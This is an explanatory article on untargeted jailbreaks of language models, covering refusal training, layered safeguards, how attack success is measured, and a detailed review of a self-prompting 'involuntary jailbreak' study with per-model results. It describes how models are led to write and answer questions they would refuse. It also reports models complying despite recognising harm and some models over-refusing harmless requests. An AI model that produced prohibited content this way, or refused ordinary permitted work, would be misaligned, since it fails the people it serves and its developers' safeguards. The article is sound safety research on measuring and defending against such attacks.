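# Untargeted jailbreaks: attacks on a language model's refusal behaviour as a whole, and how they differ from attacks with a specific harmful goal

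## Background: how models refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce content that its safeguards exist to prevent. The models discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. Their developers prohibit some kinds of output, such as instructions for building weapons or writing malware. Safeguards, sometimes called guardrails, are all the measures meant to keep such output from users: the model's own training, separate filtering systems, monitoring, and rules about who gets access.

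Most jailbreaks try to make a model answer a specific forbidden request. In an untargeted jailbreak, the attacker doesn't specify a harmful subject, and any prohibited output counts as a success. How much this difference matters depends on how models normally refuse and how researchers normally decide that an attack has succeeded.

### Refusal as a trained habit

A language model learns to continue text of every sort in the first and longest phase of its training. That phase is not designed to teach the model to decline requests, so developers add refusal later.

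They usually start with examples. The developer collects prompts together with the answers that a good assistant would give, and adjusts the model's parameters so that those answers become more probable. For a prompt x and an example answer y of n tokens, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to the next token of the example. Most of the pairs show ordinary help. Some match a harmful prompt with a refusal, and it takes few of these: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a share of about 5 per cent is often enough for safe answers to some 95 per cent of toxic prompts. The formula is the same for a refusal as for a soup recipe. Training of this kind installs no list of banned subjects. It makes a certain sort of reply likely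 after a certain sort of prompt, and it leaves open what happens with prompts unlike any in the examples.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, people or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used to score answers to sensitive prompts on whether the model had correctly complied or refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the result as brittle because it depended so heavily on the intent that the prompt seemed to show. OpenAI's o3 fully answered one technical question but refused a more openly malicious request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to r = h × s, where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A clear violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while an answer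 that stays general and offers alternatives can still get a substantial reward. A recent model may therefore "refuse" by giving a partial answer, which makes it harder to judge whether an attack worked.

OpenAI also teaches its reasoning models to work through a written policy before they answer. In use, the model applies its own learned version of the policy rather than a written rule, because the training examples leave the policy text out of the prompt.

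A model can respond differently to the same harmful prompt from one run to the next, so its refusals do not follow a fixed rule. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each, and varied only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. Each response was labelled as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts did not get the same label every time, though some of this variation is noise from the model that did the labelling. Responses varied most where people disagree about what counts as harm. For 89 per cent of copyright-related requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label, but this was true of none of the 15 self-harm requests.

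Larsen's models have 7 to 12 billion parameters. The leading commercial systems refuse more reliably, but still not every time. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models also refuse harmless requests, which is usually called over-refusal. A model may decline "Where can I shoot a good photo?" because it looks like a question about shooting a person. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of the problem to stock refusal phrases in the training examples, which encourage the model to rely on surface cues. When they trained on the reasons for refusing and dropped the stock phrases, false refusals fell and safety stayed at a comparable level. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that the training method also changes the computation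 inside the model that produces the refusal. They compared three methods, and none produced refusal that was at once spread over many components, harmless to general ability, and correctable by small edits.

Developers patch known gaps with adversarial training, in which they construct or collect attacks and train the model to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that this method is limited because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

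### The layers around the model

A model that refuses dangerous requests nine times in ten is a weak defence when an attacker can try again, so developers add other safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those used for Claude Fable 5, a commercial model. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers during the conversation, and afterwards analyses usage for patterns of misuse. OpenAI describes much the same approach. The common term is defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still stop the attack.

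A classifier is a separate system that checks prompts, answers or the model's internal activity and can block an exchange. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked the incoming prompt and a second checked the answer as the model produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the prompt classifier with one that checks the prompt first, then the answer together with the prompt. It also added small detectors that check the numbers the model computes to produce each token.

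Monitoring comes later and can cover many interactions at once. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes automatic summaries that can reveal conduct that looks innocent one message at a time, as well as account warnings and bans. Anthropic also counts access controls among its layers of protection. For example, it at first released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners.

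A request can get past a model's refusal and still be blocked by another safeguard. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its crime novels and doesn't want it to reveal the murderer. The publisher has trained the model to decline such questions, added one classifier to check questions and another to check answers, and keeps logs. A reader asks for help with a school essay on how the plot resolves. The question looks like homework, so the input classifier lets it through. The model learned to refuse from blunter questions, so it doesn't refuse this one and starts writing a paragraph that names the murderer. The output classifier detects the name and cuts the answer off before the reader learns it.

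Another reader asks whether it was the gardener, and the model answers "yes". A classifier that checks the question and answer together has enough information to block the exchange, while one that checks only answers has just a harmless word to go on. If the combined check also fails and the reader has asked about every character in turn, reviewers can find the pattern in the logs, but only after the model has revealed the ending.

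The claim that a jailbreak worked is therefore unclear unless we know which layers were running. Someone who runs a downloaded open model at home faces only its trained refusal, while someone who uses a company's website may face all of the layers without being able to tell which one stopped the request. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, so the answer may come from a different model than the one under attack.

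Adding more layers also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. Even so, it considers complete robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible".

### How researchers test a jailbreak

The best-known early jailbreaks were the "Do Anything Now" prompts for ChatGPT. Each was a reusable text to which the user added a request. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the same text worked for requests on unrelated subjects. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and tested them on a fixed set of questions from 13 forbidden scenarios.

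Nearly all later testing keeps this separation between the technique and the request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalise it in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The tester starts with a list D of harmful requests. An attack turns each request P into a new prompt P′, and the model responds to P′ with a text R. A judge J(R; P) returns 1 if R counts as a success for the original request P, and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge returns 1.

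The name is slightly misleading, because in most studies the rate is the share of *requests* that the attacker eventually got through, not the share of attempts that worked. The two can be very different. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1 per cent and K at 392, that comes to 98 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which a new method scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. The testers had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the new method, but had generated only one for the older method. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison does not establish that the new method is better.

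The list of requests also needs checking. One widely used kind is based on AI companies' usage policies, and a high score against it is weak evidence of danger because it can include requests that are acceptable to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 such prompts from an earlier study. Of the ten under "political activities", they found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable. In the earlier study, between 31 and 52 per cent of the models' responses to the full list were counted as failures even without an attack.

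Then there is the judge. It can be a person, a simple program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model with a set of instructions, which is now common because it is cheap. All of them make mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the rate that the tester should expect to measure is

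$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two equally vulnerable models (α = 0.5 for both) and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The judge overcounts successful attacks on the first model and undercounts them on the second, so the measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent. A reader would conclude that the second model is safer, although the judge's errors account for the whole difference.

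Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from the practical side in *SoK*, which reviews 272 papers and reports a large set of experiments. They treat every success rate as a property of the combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, so changing any one of these may change the rate. They also found cases where a low rate reflected a model's inability to carry out the altered request rather than its safety. The measured rate also changed when they sent identical outputs to the same judge a second time and altered only the accompanying description of the harmful behaviour.

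That last result matters for untargeted jailbreaks because this kind of judge can score a response only by comparing it with what the attacker requested. The rest of the procedure also depends on requests, since the list consists of them, the attack transforms them, and the final rate is an average over them. In self-prompting, the model writes both the questions and the answers, so the attacker supplies no P for any of these steps.

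## What it means for an attack to have no specific objective

An attacker who supplies no specific request aims for any output that the developer prohibits. To compare this aim with the usual ones, let M(x) be a model's output for a prompt x. Let J(g, y) equal 1 if the output y fulfils a harmful request g, and 0 otherwise. Let U(y) equal 1 if y contains any prohibited content, regardless of what was requested, and 0 otherwise.

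### Three kinds of attack

An objective-specific attack, also called a targeted attack, starts from a harmful request g that the attacker has fixed in advance. The attacker succeeds by finding a prompt x for which

$$J(g, M(x)) = 1$$

Most research on jailbreaks uses some version of this definition. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for chance variation in a model's output by having the attacker look for the prompt most likely to succeed, and it explicitly assumes that the goal is "predefined". Hong and colleagues explain that the judge sees the original request because the wording of the transformed one may no longer show what the attacker wanted. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) calls this way of rewriting a given request "query-disguise".

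A universal attack is one reusable technique that works on many requests. If t(g) is the prompt that a template t produces from the request g, and D is a list of requests, then t is universal on D when

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{g \in D} J(g, M(t(g))) \geq \tau$$

where τ is a share that the tester sets beforehand, such as 80 per cent. The left-hand side is the usual attack success rate. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) computes its rate this way from one response per request, and has people throw out responses that a model wrongly marked as successes, including any that are irrelevant to the request. Whether a template counts as universal depends on D and τ as well as on the template. It may pass on a list of questions about fraud and fail on a list about weapons.

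An untargeted attack has no g at all. The attacker succeeds with any prompt x for which

$$U(M(x)) = 1$$

*Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, Li and Kankanhalli, 2025) calls its self-prompting attack "untargeted in nature". The attack has no specific objective because the attacker accepts whatever subject comes up. Someone with a universal template, by contrast, still has to choose a request each time.

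Standard tests are not obviously suited to untargeted attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applies known jailbreak techniques to 264 fixed requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime or hate. It treats the hazard and the technique as independent, so a tester can combine any technique with any hazard. In an untargeted attack, the tester chooses only the technique and learns the hazard by reading the output.

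### Outputs on which J and U disagree

*Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) uses the term "para-jailbreaking" for cases where the model gives no harmful direct reply to the request but still reveals something harmful. The attack fails for an attacker who needed that particular answer (J = 0) but succeeds for one who would accept any prohibited output (U = 1). A model can also miss the malicious intent and write something entirely unrelated to it, which *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* lists as a separate category. If the unrelated text is harmless, both J and U are 0, even though the model never refused.

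Researchers have not always distinguished J from U. *SmoothLLM* (2023), a paper on defences, gives the attacker a fixed goal but defines success by a function of the response alone, leaving the link to the goal implicit. Its definition has the form of U, although the intended meaning is J. The two give the same result when the model either refuses or answers the question, but they differ in cases of para-jailbreaking. The MLCommons test also mixes them to some extent, since its requests come from a fixed list but its judges decide whether the response violates a written safety standard.

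A difficulty specific to U is that some outputs are harmful only in the context of the question. The publisher's chatbot revealed the murderer by answering "yes", and no function of the output alone could flag that answer as harmful. Self-prompting largely avoids this problem because the model writes the question into its output, so a judge can read the question and answer together.

### The easiest goal to reach and the hardest to rule out

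Suppose that nobody could fulfil any of the requests under discussion without producing prohibited content. Then J(g, y) = 1 always implies U(y) = 1, and every success of an objective-specific attack is also an untargeted success. The converse fails, as para-jailbreaking shows. For any prompt x, therefore,

$$\Pr[U(M(x)) = 1] \;\geq\; \max_{g}\, \Pr[J(g, M(x)) = 1]$$

The assumption fails for the acceptable requests that Chouldechova and colleagues found on a published list, because a good answer to one of them gives J = 1 and U = 0. The inequality always holds for requests that really are prohibited.

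An attack's success rate can depend heavily on whether the attacker has a specific objective. Suppose a prompt makes a model write one prohibited answer on every run, and the answer is equally likely to be about any of 25 subjects. As an untargeted attack, it succeeds 100 per cent of the time. An attacker who needs one particular subject succeeds 4 per cent of the time, and has to run the prompt 17 times for an even chance of getting it.

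An attacker without a fixed goal can also choose the subjects on which refusal is weakest. Larsen's small models varied far more from run to run on copyright than on self-harm, and a single lapse on any subject counts as an untargeted success. Sometimes the attacker does not even need a jailbreak. The eight open models that Maple and colleagues tested gave unsafe responses to 11.08 per cent of the undisguised requests, though this figure may be somewhat too high because the automated judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

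The inequality compares two standards of success for the same prompt. When the prompts differ, either a self-prompting attack or an objective-specific one can work more often. For example, a model that follows complicated instructions poorly may fail at self-prompting but readily answer a disguised question.

The defender, by contrast, has a harder task in the untargeted case. To prevent a targeted attack on a single request g, the defender must ensure that J(g, M(x)) = 0 for every possible prompt x. To prevent untargeted attacks, the defender must ensure that U(M(x)) = 0 for every x. This condition covers all prohibited requests, including those nobody has thought of, so a single failure on any of them violates it.

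A defence is supposed to hold against all attacks. Testing can show that it falls short of this standard, but can hardly show that it meets it. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) measures a defence by the share of an attack's prompts for which the output stays safe. It treats the share under any one attack as an upper limit on the defence's real strength, because another attack may lower it.

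### What an untargeted success does not prove

If an untargeted attack can succeed so easily, its success alone is not strong evidence that the model's refusal behaviour has broken down. People tend to conflate three claims about an attack: that it has no specific goal, that it works across topics, and that it disables refusal as a whole.

Anyone can read an attack prompt and see whether it includes a specific goal. Checking whether the attack works across topics requires collecting the model's outputs and sorting them by subject. The claim that an attack disables refusal as a whole is much stronger, because it means the model under attack would refuse almost nothing that its developer prohibits, including requests that were never tested.

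An attack can have one of these properties without the others. A prompt that names no goal might lead a model to write about the same kind of petty fraud every time. A universal template works across topics, although it names a goal on every use. It need not disable refusal as a whole, because with τ at 80 per cent the model can still refuse a fifth of the list. Maple and colleagues found that jailbreak techniques applied to all eleven hazards raised the rate of unsafe responses most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, so the attacks did not weaken the safeguards evenly.

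Even when an untargeted attack produces outputs on many topics, it does not show that the model's refusal behaviour has failed as a whole, because the model generated the questions itself. They may be the ones its training covers least well. Other subjects may be missing because the model would still refuse them, or only because they did not come up. To find out, a tester has to supply requests on those subjects, which makes the test objective-specific again. Guo and colleagues hedge the broader claim in their summary, writing that such attacks "may potentially compromise the entire guardrail structure".

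### The Purple Problem

Kim and colleagues devised a harmless setting that makes this easier to see. They defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital letter. A one-line program can therefore compute U without error, whereas nobody can state exactly what U covers in the real world.

ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions whose answers might involve the forbidden word, "purple", 285 of which were set aside for testing. They cover 17 topics, including science, history, sports and fairy tales. One example is "What colour results from mixing red and blue?" An objective-specific attacker picks that question as g and wants a reply that answers it with the forbidden word. If the model replies that purple is a popular colour for curtains, U = 1 because the reply contains the word, but J = 0 because it doesn't answer the question. If the model replies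 with "a color that is intermediate between the two", as one of the trained models did, both U and J are 0.

A universal attacker looks for one template that works across the test set. With τ at 80 per cent, the template must get the model to use the forbidden word, "purple", in a proper answer to at least 228 of the 285 questions. An untargeted attacker asks none of these questions, and could succeed by having the model write a colour quiz with "purple" in one of the answers.

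The quiz prompt contains no forbidden question, but its outputs all concern colours, so they are no evidence about history or sport. They also don't show that the ban on the word is gone, because the model might still avoid saying "purple" when asked directly about a pop star's hair. Quizzes on all 17 topics would be better evidence, but the model would still have picked its own questions. The convincing test would be to ask the model the 285 prepared questions while the attack is in place and check whether it says "purple" wherever the answer calls for it.

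Kim and colleagues then tried to enforce the ban on three small open models. Before training, the models kept the word out of only 11 to 15 per cent of their answers. After training with the more effective of two methods, they kept it out of every answer to the test questions. When the researchers attacked the trained models, no model avoided the word in more than 3.5 per cent of answers. Further training on examples of attacks raised the share of answers without the word back to 100 per cent against new attacks of the same kind, but it fell below 9 per cent once the researchers adapted their attack to the new training. Three defences applied to the prompt, such as rewording it, also failed against adapted attacks, and the best of them kept the word out of only 37.5 per cent of answers.

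This experiment falls between two of the definitions. The researchers reused their attacks on many questions, as a universal attacker would, but they counted every response that contained the word. A response can contain "purple" without answering the question, so the results establish U = 1 but do not determine J. They do show how hard it is to make U(M(x)) equal 0 for every x by training alone, even when U is as simple as checking for one word. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had full access to them, unlike someone attacking a commercial chatbot.

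One defence does meet the standard by construction. A program that withholds every output containing "purple" will never let the word through, whatever the prompt and whoever chose the question. Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to a published test of toxic language. Filtering cut the toxicity of five models from between 32 and 92 per cent to zero and did not change their scores on an ordinary question-answering test. But the same tool filtered and scored the outputs, so the zero was guaranteed.

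With real harms, the main difficulty is defining which outputs are unsafe, rather than enforcing the definition. Any filter only approximates the true set of unsafe outputs, and it can be too strict. When Kim and colleagues applied a classifier built for a well-known jailbreak test to one model's answers to ordinary questions, it rejected 64.3 per cent of them. A filter can also be too lenient, which helps untargeted attackers more. They accept any prohibited output, so they can use any gap in the filter, while an attacker with a specific objective benefits only if the answer they want falls into the gap.

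### Older meanings of "targeted" and "untargeted"

The terms for targeted and untargeted attacks are older than chatbots, and their meaning has changed at least once. In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. Biggio and Roli (2017) build on that work in *Wild Patterns*. In their terms, a targeted attack tries to get a specific set of samples misclassified, for instance to reach one particular user, while an indiscriminate attack tries to get any sample misclassified. An indiscriminate attacker might be content with any intrusion that the detector passes as normal, which is close to an untargeted jailbreak.

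Research on image recognition used the words differently. There the attacker takes one picture x with the correct label y and alters it slightly to produce x′. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes C for the program that assigns the labels, and defines the two kinds of attack as

$$\text{untargeted: } C(x') \neq y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } C(x') = y^{*}$$

where y* is a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. With a photograph of a cat, an untargeted attacker is satisfied with any answer except "cat", while a targeted attacker insists on, say, "lorry". The target is now an output, where in the older usage it was an input. Biggio and Roli treat these as two separate scales and call the image researchers' distinction "specific" and "generic" errors, because they expected the double use of "targeted" to cause confusion. The image researchers' usage has survived all the same,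 and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) defines the terms in the same way.

As with jailbreaks, every targeted success against an image classifier is also an untargeted one, since a cat picture labelled "lorry" has not been labelled "cat". *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) notes that an attacker can carry out an untargeted attack by running several targeted ones and keeping whichever needs the smallest change to the picture. It also reports that targeted attacks need larger changes and succeed less often. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also describes larger changes as typical of targeted attacks. This is decent evidence, though from a neighbouring field, that attackers find the untargeted goal easier in practice.

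The comparison with untargeted image attacks has limits. A picture has a finite number of wrong labels, so an attacker can try them one by one, but nobody can list every prohibited text. More importantly, an untargeted jailbreak has no given request to start from, whereas even an untargeted image attack starts with a particular picture.

Spam is a better parallel for the difference between J and U. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, point out that early work on spam filters began with a malicious message and altered it to escape detection, whereas image researchers usually begin with an innocent picture. Two altered spam emails may both get past the filter, although one has lost so much of its original content that it no longer serves the spammer's purpose, such as selling a product.

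*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) lists targeted attacks, untargeted attacks and jailbreaks as three separate categories. In that survey, an untargeted attack makes a model give any incorrect output, so making a chatbot misread a road sign would count even though the output isn't prohibited.

The most likely source of confusion is *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is a response to earlier methods that steer a model towards a fixed piece of text, where the "target" is the wording of the reply. Huang and colleagues drop the fixed wording and instead try to make the output as likely as possible to count as unsafe, in whatever words. They still start from a given harmful request, however, so the attacker has a g from the beginning, even though the objective itself is closer to U than to J.

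A later version of the paper is titled *NonTextual Target Attack*, which describes the method better because the attack does have a target, though not a textual one. That version reports an average success rate of 96.8 per cent on AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. Despite the original title, this figure belongs with the results of attacks that have a specific objective, because the testers supplied the requests.

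## The self-prompting study: what was tested and what was found

Most of the evidence on untargeted jailbreaks comes from one study of self-prompting. Guo and colleagues posted the first version online on 18 August 2025. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in 2026, with the added subtitle *On Self-Prompting Attacks*.

Guo and colleagues changed how they described their results between versions. In August 2025, they wrote that their prompt worked on "the majority of leading LLMs". For the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year, they wrote that it worked on almost all the leading models they had tested, and claimed "universal effectiveness". In the journal version, they wrote "near-universal" instead, which is more accurate because two of OpenAI's models resisted the attack. The counts that follow are all from the August 2025 version.

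### The test

Guo and colleagues sent each model the same prompt 100 times. Each time, they asked for ten questions that the model would normally reject, with full answers, and ten harmless questions. A model that complied completely would write 1,000 unsafe answers.

The researchers tested the leading commercial models of mid-2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4. They also tested smaller and older models from some of the same companies, and open models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

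The judge was Llama Guard 4, a Meta classifier that marks texts as safe or unsafe and assigns each unsafe text to one of 14 topics. The researchers needed these topic labels because they had not chosen the topics themselves. They also liked the classifier's tidy output. In preliminary experiments, its verdicts agreed closely with those of people and GPT-4.1.

The models labelled each of their own questions as harmless or as one to refuse. Guo and colleagues counted an unsafe answer only if the model had labelled the question as one to refuse. They attributed the other unsafe answers to hallucination or a failure to follow instructions.

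Suppose a model trained to avoid the word "purple" writes ten questions that it labels as forbidden and ten that it labels as ordinary. The word appears in eight answers from the first group and one from the second. The attempt counts as a success with eight unsafe answers, because the count includes only answers to questions labelled as forbidden. One unsafe answer in that group would have been enough for success.

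### How often the attack worked

Most of the leading models produced unsafe answers in more than 90 of the 100 attempts. For three of them, Guo and colleagues also ran the test without the harmless questions:

| Model | Version of the test | Successful attempts out of 100 | Unsafe answers per successful attempt | Unsafe answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | with harmless questions | 94 | 9.07 | 853 |
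| GPT-4.1 | without | 90 | 8.24 | about 742 |
| Grok 4 | with harmless questions | 93 | 8.09 | 752 |
| Grok 4 | without | 94 | 9.27 | about 871 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | with harmless questions | 91 | 8.24 | about 750 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | without | 94 | 8.22 | about 773 |

The totals marked "about" come from multiplying the two columns before them. For GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, the same multiplication gives the totals that Guo and colleagues published for the version with harmless questions, so the averages cover only successful attempts. GPT-4.1 averaged 9.07 unsafe answers per successful attempt, but about 8.5 per attempt across all 100.

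Claude Opus 4.1 belongs to the same group by number of successful attempts, because the attack nearly always succeeded, but it wrote only 601 of the 1,000 unsafe answers that the prompt asked for. The other 40 per cent or so either never appeared or did not count as unsafe, compared with about 15 per cent for GPT-4.1.

The study can't rank GPT-4.1 against Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on this measure because the differences between them are too small. With 94 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate for that prompt could plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 97 per cent. The study does show that none of these models reliably refused the prompt.

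Guo and colleagues concluded that dropping the harmless questions made little difference. This is true of the number of successful attempts, which changed by at most four. The total number of unsafe answers changed more, but not in a consistent direction. Without the harmless questions, Grok 4 wrote about 119 more unsafe answers and GPT-4.1 about 111 fewer. The attack therefore does not depend on the harmless questions. The researchers kept them to show that a model could tell the two kinds of question apart.

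### Why some models scored low

The models that produced few unsafe answers did so for very different reasons, and only some of those reasons have to do with safety:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 and o3 | Resisted the attack, but also refused many harmless requests |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | Complied in many attempts and refused in others |
| DeepSeek R1 | Often lost track of the required output in cluttered reasoning |
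| GPT-4.1-mini | Confused the safe questions with the unsafe ones |
| Llama 3.3-70B, Llama 4 Scout | Wrote only harmless questions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 | Mostly repeated the instructions |

The models in the last three rows mostly scored low because they could not carry out the task, a pattern Hong and colleagues also found. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to write much of anything, rather than declining to write prohibited content. DeepSeek's models show the same effect, since V3, the base model from which DeepSeek built R1, followed the instructions far more consistently than R1.

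GPT-4.1-mini may even have written more unsafe material than its score reflects. When a model swaps the labels, its unsafe answers end up under questions marked as harmless, and the counting rule excludes them. The harmless output from the two Llama models is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues attribute it to weak instruction-following, but a model that has learned to avoid prohibited subjects without openly refusing would produce the same thing.

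Much earlier work on jailbreaks used small open models, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Self-prompting is unusual because it often doesn't work at all on such models, which can't follow the instructions well enough. A developer who tested only a small model could wrongly conclude that a larger one was safe too.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the clearest exceptions among the capable models. To find out why they resisted, Guo and colleagues removed the request for unsafe questions, so the prompt asked only for harmless ones. Both models still refused frequently, often with a stock apology. The researchers interpreted this as over-refusal, and it suggests that the two models were not distinguishing carefully between harmful and harmless requests.

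It is less clear that o1 and o3 were overcautious in general. The altered prompt was still odd, and the models may have reacted to its form. Measuring over-refusal in ordinary use would require ordinary questions, like the one about where to shoot a good photo. If the models did react to the form, that was a workable defence against this prompt, but it would also lead them to refuse the occasional harmless prompt that resembles it.

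Given these observations, the researchers saw little need to test GPT-5, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. This was a mistake, or at least a missed opportunity, because OpenAI had changed how it rewarded answers when training GPT-5. The behaviour of o1 and o3 is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-5 would have responded.

### What the models wrote about

All the models wrote mostly about non-violent crime. Indiscriminate weapons came up more often than most other subjects, but far less often than non-violent crime. The pattern varied little between companies, or between successive versions of a model such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Google's Gemini models covered a wider range of topics than the rest.

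Some models produced few or no unsafe answers on certain topics. Only one of GPT-4.1's 853 unsafe answers was about self-harm, Grok 4 wrote none about elections, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote none about sex crimes. The same models produced many more unsafe answers on these topics when the researchers restricted the prompt to one of them, so the gaps are not evidence of stronger safeguards.

Guo and colleagues ask whether the distribution reflects something internal to the models, the frequency of such material in their training data, or the make-up of unsafe material in the real world, but they leave the question open. A simpler explanation for part of it may be that the categories differ in breadth. In Llama Guard 4, "non-violent crimes" includes fraud, theft, drug offences and hacking, whereas "elections" covers little more than false information about voting. If a model picked forbidden questions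 at random from a long and varied list, the broad category would still be the most common.

The task probably influenced the topics too. The prompt asks for questions that a model would reject, so a capable model is likely to write typical examples. The topics may therefore reflect what models associate with refusal rather than where their refusal is weakest. That would also explain why models from rival companies produced such similar lists, though overlapping training data would too. The study also used the same prompt and judge for every model, and either could have skewed the results.

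### What "involuntary" means

In Grok 4, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5, among others, the number of questions that a model labelled as unsafe was close to the number of its answers that the judge marked as unsafe. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the models seemed able to identify the questions they should refuse but answered them anyway, which is why the attack is called an "involuntary jailbreak".

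Failure to recognise the harm is an unlikely reason for the model's answer here, because the model wrote the question itself and marked it as one to refuse. In the many jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request, by contrast, the model may answer because it has not recognised the harm.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. It compares only totals, which can match even if the labels and the verdicts disagree on individual questions. The counting rule also makes a match more likely, because an unsafe answer counts only when the model has labelled its question as unsafe. The labels are also requested in the prompt, so a model that follows instructions well will write ten questions of the required kind and label them accordingly, much as it would label ten sentences as French if asked for ten French sentences.

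In a case study, Guo and colleagues asked one leading model for its thoughts on the prompt. The model correctly identified it as a likely jailbreak attempt, but then wrote unsafe questions and answers "seemingly without conscious intent", which is why they call the behaviour involuntary. Elsewhere they compare the prompt to veritaserum, the truth potion in the Harry Potter novels.

The results don't show that the prompt overcomes a will or draws out a secret, as both images suggest. In people, an involuntary act is one that happens without or against the person's intention, so applying the word literally to a model would require evidence that the model intended to refuse. The study has evidence of only two outputs, a label (or, in the case study, a description of the prompt as an attack) and an answer. These don't show that the model was inclined to refuse while it wrote the answer, or that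 something overrode that inclination.

A model can also produce both outputs if it has learned from ordinary text which questions people consider harmful, and so labels them correctly, but hasn't learned to refuse this sort of prompt. Guo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model's attention shifts to completing the task, which doesn't require an inner struggle either.

A related failure occurs in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) describes cases in which such a model recognises that a user's question is harmful, then overrides that judgement in later steps. These cases are better evidence of a reversal than a label is, because the recognition and the override both appear in the model's reasoning. They differ from self-prompting because the user supplies the question. In both, the model can recognise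 harm and still fail to refuse, so training a model to recognise harm more accurately would not necessarily fix either problem.

### How far the results reach

The study's biggest limitation is that it rests on one prompt. Sending the same text 100 times measures how much a model's response varies by chance, not how often other self-prompting attacks would work. The researchers also tried two variations, one without the harmless questions and one with a fixed topic, and the attack still worked in both cases. They expect that a company could easily block this prompt but would have much more trouble with the countless possible variants. That is plausible, but their counts don't test it.

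The main results also depend on a single classifier, Llama Guard 4, which was used to decide both whether an answer was unsafe and which topic it belonged to. An error in the classifier would therefore affect every model's score and the distribution of topics. Its agreement with people in preliminary experiments supports the broad result, and a count as high as 853 unsafe answers out of 1,000 would still be high if some of the classifications were wrong. Smaller differences, such as the gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, are more vulnerable to its mistakes.

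An answer that the judge marks as unsafe may be of little use to a criminal. Guo and colleagues considered the immediate risk limited, partly because some outputs lacked specific detail, although they thought an attacker might be able to get more detail. A vague answer counts as a success just as a detailed one does, as long as the judge marks it as unsafe.

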